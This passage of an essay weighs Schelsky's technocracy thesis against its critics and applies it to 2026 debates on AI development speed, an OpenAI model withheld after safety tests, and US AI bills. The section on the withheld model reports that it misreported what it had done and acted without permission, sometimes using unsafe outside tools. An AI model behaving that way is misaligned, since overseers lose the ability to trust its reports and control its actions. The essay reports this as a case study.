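Lenk (1986), in *Socio-Philosophical Notes on the Implications of Computer Revolution*, denied that computers must lead to technocracy and suggested that they could help create a more humane society. He was gloomier in *Advances in the Philosophy of Technology* (Lenk 1998), where he listed thirty characteristics of modern technology, among them systems-technocratic tendencies, which he said he had predicted 25 years earlier. He expected people to discuss and tackle political, cultural and human problems increasingly by systems-technological means, and thought this might even partly solve some of them. He also counted the fragility of tightly connected systems as a systems-technocratic danger, giving citywide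 blackouts as an example. In *Technocracy* he called computerocracy an "imminent danger", and the publisher's description of his *Global TechnoScience and Responsibility* (2007) still mentions "systems technocracies".

Lenk's 1973 prediction was reasonable but vague. He did not say how much systems engineering would amount to systems technocracy, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. He also blurred his distinction between describing a trend and criticising it. In the 1998 list, he moved within a few lines from the spread of systems-technological administration to its dangers, without explaining what was wrong with a traffic model that works and that voters can overrule.

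Some of the 1998 list is surprisingly close to Schelsky. Lenk observed that developers often search systematically through technical possibilities and only afterwards find or create a need for the result. Schelsky had made much the same point when he said that the means determine the ends. Lenk also described programs that supervise other programs, and systems so large that no individual can bear responsibility for what they do. Technology, he wrote, "appears to take on the characteristic of a fate or destiny", but he went on to treat responsibility as a problem that people still had to solve. Still, by 1998 he was more willing than most of Schelsky's critics to admit that the lecture had described something real.

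His remedy comes from *Technocracy*, so it is safer to treat it as his later view than as the conclusion of the 1973 volume. He recommended a pragmatic middle path between an inhumanly efficient technocracy, ruthless power politics and a "vulgar democracy devoid of intelligence". He argued that as problems become more complex, governments need more specialists, but also generalists who can connect different fields. He wanted experts and non-experts to work together on solutions in the common interest, even where only a few specialists understand all the details.

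This resembles Habermas's pragmatist model, with less confidence in public discussion and more in broadly educated advisers. It would probably improve many decisions, since a generalist may notice that the engineers omitted the flooded valley from their table. But generalists also have their own priorities, and if everyone defers to them, they become another kind of ruling expert. Lenk's appeal to the common interest is also in tension with his argument that people hold a plurality of values. A council that followed his advice would still need a rule for who decides when the engineers, the generalists and the residents disagree about how much safety is worth.

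## Has the thesis held up, and what does it offer to arguments about governing technology now?

At the German sociologists' congress in Hamburg in 1986, Greven and Haferkamp compared Schelsky's lecture with twenty-five years of West German politics, and both rejected its thesis. Greven argued that the thesis is false as a description, an ideology when applied to the present, and a utopia (or a nightmare) when projected into the future. Haferkamp concluded that the technical state was "by and large" a myth of sociology. Lenk came to a similar verdict in *Technocracy*. Experts had gained a privileged position in some fields, he wrote, but politics had not withered, and the opposite seemed closer to the truth.

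### Did political conflict disappear?

Greven's main argument does not depend on data. In every society, people decide which values bind everyone and redistribute part of what the economy produces. Both decisions leave some people better off than others. Technology could make these decisions unnecessary only by ending scarcity or by bringing everyone to want the same things, and Greven found nobody in the debate who had shown that it was ending scarcity. He also thought Schelsky had misdescribed democracy. Schelsky wrote as if there were a single will of the people that technical necessity could replace, but Greven thought democracy had always been a way for people with different convictions and interests to press their claims.

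This is convincing, but it only shows that technology cannot abolish politics altogether. Politicians might still have less and less to decide. Greven's list of live disputes is weak evidence against this, because alongside nuclear plants it includes abortion law, NATO membership and the recognition of East Germany, which few people would expect technical experts to settle.

His two longer examples are better, since both come from fields full of technology. The first is car traffic. Governments had put enormous resources into a transport system built around private cars, and Greven attributed this to a mixture of social values and political decisions. Schelsky's circle of problems and solutions may well explain why a country with many cars keeps building roads, but not why the money first went to roads rather than railways.

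The second is weapons development, which Greven considered the main driver of technical progress in the twentieth century. He argued that asking who benefits from it reveals material interests, not laws of technology. Material interests probably do explain which weapons an army buys and from whom. But when a rival country deploys a new missile, a defence minister is under pressure to respond, whoever profits from the contract. Greven doesn't address this pressure, which is the hardest part of the thesis to dismiss.

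His complaint about radical opponents of technology rests on the same argument. They held that some decisions were irreversible and that later generations would bear the consequences, so an ordinary majority had no right to impose them. The legal scholar Ulrich Preuss spoke of a "new category of problems". Greven accepted that the dangers could be grave, but replied that somebody still has to decide, and that the danger does not determine how the decision should be made. A parliament might sensibly require a two-thirds majority for anything irreversible, but that would itself be a political choice about how much caution it wants.

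### What happened in West Germany

Haferkamp doubted that the parts of Schelsky's theory were consistent with each other. If science makes more things possible, people should have more goals to choose from, as they have in medicine. New techniques also bring new suppliers, who want power in return for what they offer, and this disturbs the existing order. So there is no particular reason to expect a society that relies more on science to become quiet.

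Haferkamp also observed that the conservative federal government of the 1980s often gave no scientific reasons for its policies and argued openly from ideology, although the Social Democrats before it had liked to present their policies as scientific. Ministries still commissioned expert reports, but interest politics took priority. Attempts to control the population more efficiently had also gone badly. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped the census law of 1983, and he took its reasoning, that ordinary citizens need protection when they exercise their basic rights, as strong evidence against total control.

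The plan closest to Schelsky's model came from Horst Herold, who ran the Federal Criminal Police Office from 1971 to 1981. Herold wanted computers to continuously analyse all criminal files, about 15 million, so that the findings could guide legislation and policing. Haferkamp thought the plan would have defeated itself. The criminology of the time blamed crime on poverty or on the power of some groups to define what counts as a crime, so Herold would have had to recommend a more equal society. Haferkamp's view is too optimistic, because a police chief can also use such files to decide where to send patrols without addressing the causes of crime.

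Haferkamp had better evidence against the "quiet society", the prediction that people would submit, than against the claim that rulers were coming to depend on technical knowledge. In 1986 he saw more protest, crime and violent resistance than in 1961, 1966 or 1976. Members of the new protest movements complained loudly about the "technical state", and politicians listened, which would be hard to explain if the state had mastered the techniques of control. He admitted that his balance of growing and shrinking controls was a rough estimate. On the government's use of science, he offered mostly an impression of its style.

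Haring later weakened that claim too. Schelsky had pointed to the growing number of expert reports, but she observed that governments often choose experts who will support a policy they have already adopted. More reports may therefore not mean that governments depend more on science. She also denied that technology develops on its own, since states steer research through what they fund and forbid.

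By the time she wrote, Germany had loosened the restrictions on stem cell research that serve as her example, and she conceded that Schelsky might have used this to support his case. The support would be weak, because relaxing a limit is also a decision made by parliament. He would need to show that such limits nearly always give way, whatever voters want, and one country's stem cell law isn't enough evidence for that.

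### What speaks for Schelsky

The dispute over Stuttgart 21, a plan to move the city's main railway station underground, supports both sides. According to Hacke's *Stuttgart 21* (2011), the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg backed the project in October 2006 by 115 votes to 15, with only the Greens against. Officials had excluded critical experts from the start and refused to consider alternative plans. The federal government, the state, the city and the national railway company all took part, with some funding from the European Union, so citizens couldn't tell who was responsible. Hacke suspected that in the end even the politicians who approved the plan believed they were carrying out an anonymous necessity.

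People had made the decision seem necessary by excluding the alternatives, though the process looks very much like Schelsky's apparatus that nobody rules. Mass protests followed, and the state government had to appoint a mediator. Hacke notes that the theory has no place for such protests. Schelsky's model describes how the decision felt from inside the procedure much better than how it came about.

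The protests also came late. Hacke blames both the citizens who had ignored the plans for years and the politicians who were happy to be left alone. He contrasts Stuttgart with Berlin's new main station. Builders there demolished a recently renovated listed building and costs soared, but few residents felt affected, so there was no serious protest. A lack of protest therefore doesn't show that a project had no alternative, or that people would have approved of it if they had looked more closely.

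Hacke and Haring both think Schelsky noticed something real. Hacke writes that in the 1960s the growing welfare state did seem to have no alternative, and individual citizens saw less and less room to shape it. Haring adds that parties and ministries rely on more and more specialists, and that many people trust experts more than what they see as party cliques. She thinks the thesis is more persuasive with "the economy" in place of "technology". This change would help explain why the thesis has lasted, but it also removes what was distinctive about it and brings it close to Offe's view that the constraints come from how property is organised.

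A more modest lesson concerns timing. In a second encyclopedia entry, *Technocracy*, the anthropologist David Hakken warns that the social effects of a complex system are very hard to reverse once people have started building it. He recommends the consensus conferences held in Scandinavia, where a cross-section of the public questions experts before a large project begins. In Stuttgart, this might at least have brought the alternatives into the open while they were still cheap to adopt, though such a conference can't help if its organisers present only one plan.

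### "Others will continue"

One common argument about necessity today concerns competition. In late 2026 AI companies disclosed discoveries that affected some forms of encryption, and people began to ask whether such research should slow down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed caution about when to publish but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that mathematical discoveries will not stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that adversaries won't stop because legitimate researchers do. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography and, as the article discloses, co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She doesn't mention Schelsky or technocracy, so the comparison that follows is an interpretation of her argument.

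The factual part of the argument is about what rivals would find, and how soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a widely used cipher has a flaw, and that replacing the cipher takes three years once defenders know about it. If defenders find the flaw in year 1, they finish replacing the cipher in year 4. If they pause for three years, they find it in year 4 and finish in year 7. If rivals discover the flaw on their own in year 5, the pause leaves everyone exposed for two years. But if rivals working alone would need ten years, the pause does no harm, and publishing the flaw in year 1 would be the dangerous choice because rivals could exploit it for three years.

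Goldwasser proposes that defenders keep researching but tell only those who have to repair the system. This makes them safe by year 4 whichever guess about the rivals is right, as long as nothing leaks. Her conclusion also depends on the goal that banks, hospitals and ordinary people should be able to keep their data secret. Almost everyone shares this goal, though an intelligence service that wants to read foreign messages may not. Greiffenhagen's condition for a purely factual decision is that people already agree on the relevant values, and here they come about as close to that as they ever do.

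The argument gets weaker when people use it to defend building more capable AI as fast as possible. A flaw in a cipher exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so finding it helps people repair it, but a dangerous AI model does not exist until somebody trains it. A company that races because its rivals are racing adds to the danger it worries about and gives those rivals the same excuse.

The excuse can still be honest, since a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, just as the defence minister can't remove the other side's missile. But companies acting together could change that situation, as could governments able to bind them all. If every company would rather slow down together than race, the obstacle is that none can be sure the others will keep their word, and inspections might remove that doubt. If some would cheat whenever they could get away with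 it, an agreement also needs penalties. How well inspections would work is a hard factual question.

The heads of the leading AI companies evidently don't regard the pace of development as a law of nature. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in September 2026 in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. Calling for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down first, so this is weak evidence of what either would do alone.

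Even a perfect forecast of what rivals will do would not settle whether a country should slow down. Suppose everyone agreed that one country's slowdown would delay dangerous systems by only six months. Some people would consider six months of preparation well worth the lost income, and others would not. People who call a slowdown futile often mean that it would achieve less than they think it should, which is a value judgement.

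### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The decision is evidence against the idea that people always use whatever they can build. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, gives the reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission, sometimes even using outside tools that might be unsafe.

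One such case is enough to refute the technological imperative as a strict law, but it is weaker evidence against a tendency. Zeff calls the decision rare for a major developer, and OpenAI expected its future models to be more capable still, so a defender of Schelsky could describe it as a delay. OpenAI had also already built the model and refrained only from releasing it.

The case is more useful for asking who decides. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, the company made the decision, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained it to the press. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Tests can measure how often a model misreports its actions, but they can't determine what rate is acceptable. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which is a sensible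 way to notice that something has got worse. But a company that relied on this comparison alone could release a model that deceived people as often as the last one, without asking whether that was too often.

The decision counts against the idea that technology rules and, if anything, supports the worry about expertocracy. A private company's staff set a standard for a product that many people would have used, and those people had no say. The staff may well have chosen correctly. A commercial motive would not make their choice wrong, but it would matter for predicting what the company does next time, when the safer choice may cost it more.

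### Who decides what is too dangerous?

US legislators are now trying to take some of these decisions away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Under MONITOR, a company would also need approval before releasing a model.

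This arrangement seems to divide the work neatly, with evaluators measuring the danger and officials acting on the result. But "dangerous" is not something an evaluator can measure. Suppose that evaluators put the chance that a model will cause a serious disaster at 5%. Call the harm of the disaster *H* and the benefit of a harmless release *B*. If the regulator simply compares expected harm with expected benefit, it should block the model when the probability of disaster *p* satisfies

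*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Someone who thinks the disaster would be nine times as bad as the release would be good should block the model only if the chance of disaster is above 10%, and so would allow this one, while someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad should block any model above 1%, including this one. Both accept the evaluators' figure, so better tests can't show which of them is right, as with the two power plants. Using expected values is also a choice, since a cautious legislature might want to rule out some disasters even if that meant giving up almost any benefit.

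In practice evaluators will rarely be able to give a figure like 5% with any confidence, so the burden of proof matters. If a company needs approval first, as under MONITOR, a model whose safety is in doubt stays off the market, but the same model can be released if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous before blocking it. Evaluators can say how uncertain they are, but elected representatives should decide who bears the risk of that uncertainty.

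They also have to decide what the evaluators look for. Haring tests technocracy against the political scientist Robert Dahl's criteria for democracy, one of which is that citizens have final control over the agenda. A regulator that tests only for help with cyberattacks will find nothing about lost jobs, however competent its staff. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 concentrated on catastrophic risks and the largest developers. That priority is defensible, but no evaluation could have produced it. Nor could an evaluation determine how much power the states should have. The July version sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, whereas none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

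Schelsky would have expected legislators to delegate most of this. Few of them can judge an evaluation of an AI model, and they may be tempted to write "unacceptable risk" into a statute and leave the regulator to define it. Some delegation is unavoidable because Congress can't vote on every test. But it could set the burden of proof, specify which kinds of harm count, and require the regulator to publish the evaluators' estimates separately from its own decision, much as a council can ask its engineers for scores and weights separately.

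The choice of evaluators needs the same attention. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An outside auditor may well catch problems that a company's own staff overlook or play down. But if the company can choose its auditor, Haring's observation about ministers and their experts also applies to the company, and a favourable report may show only that it chose an auditor it expected to be favourable.
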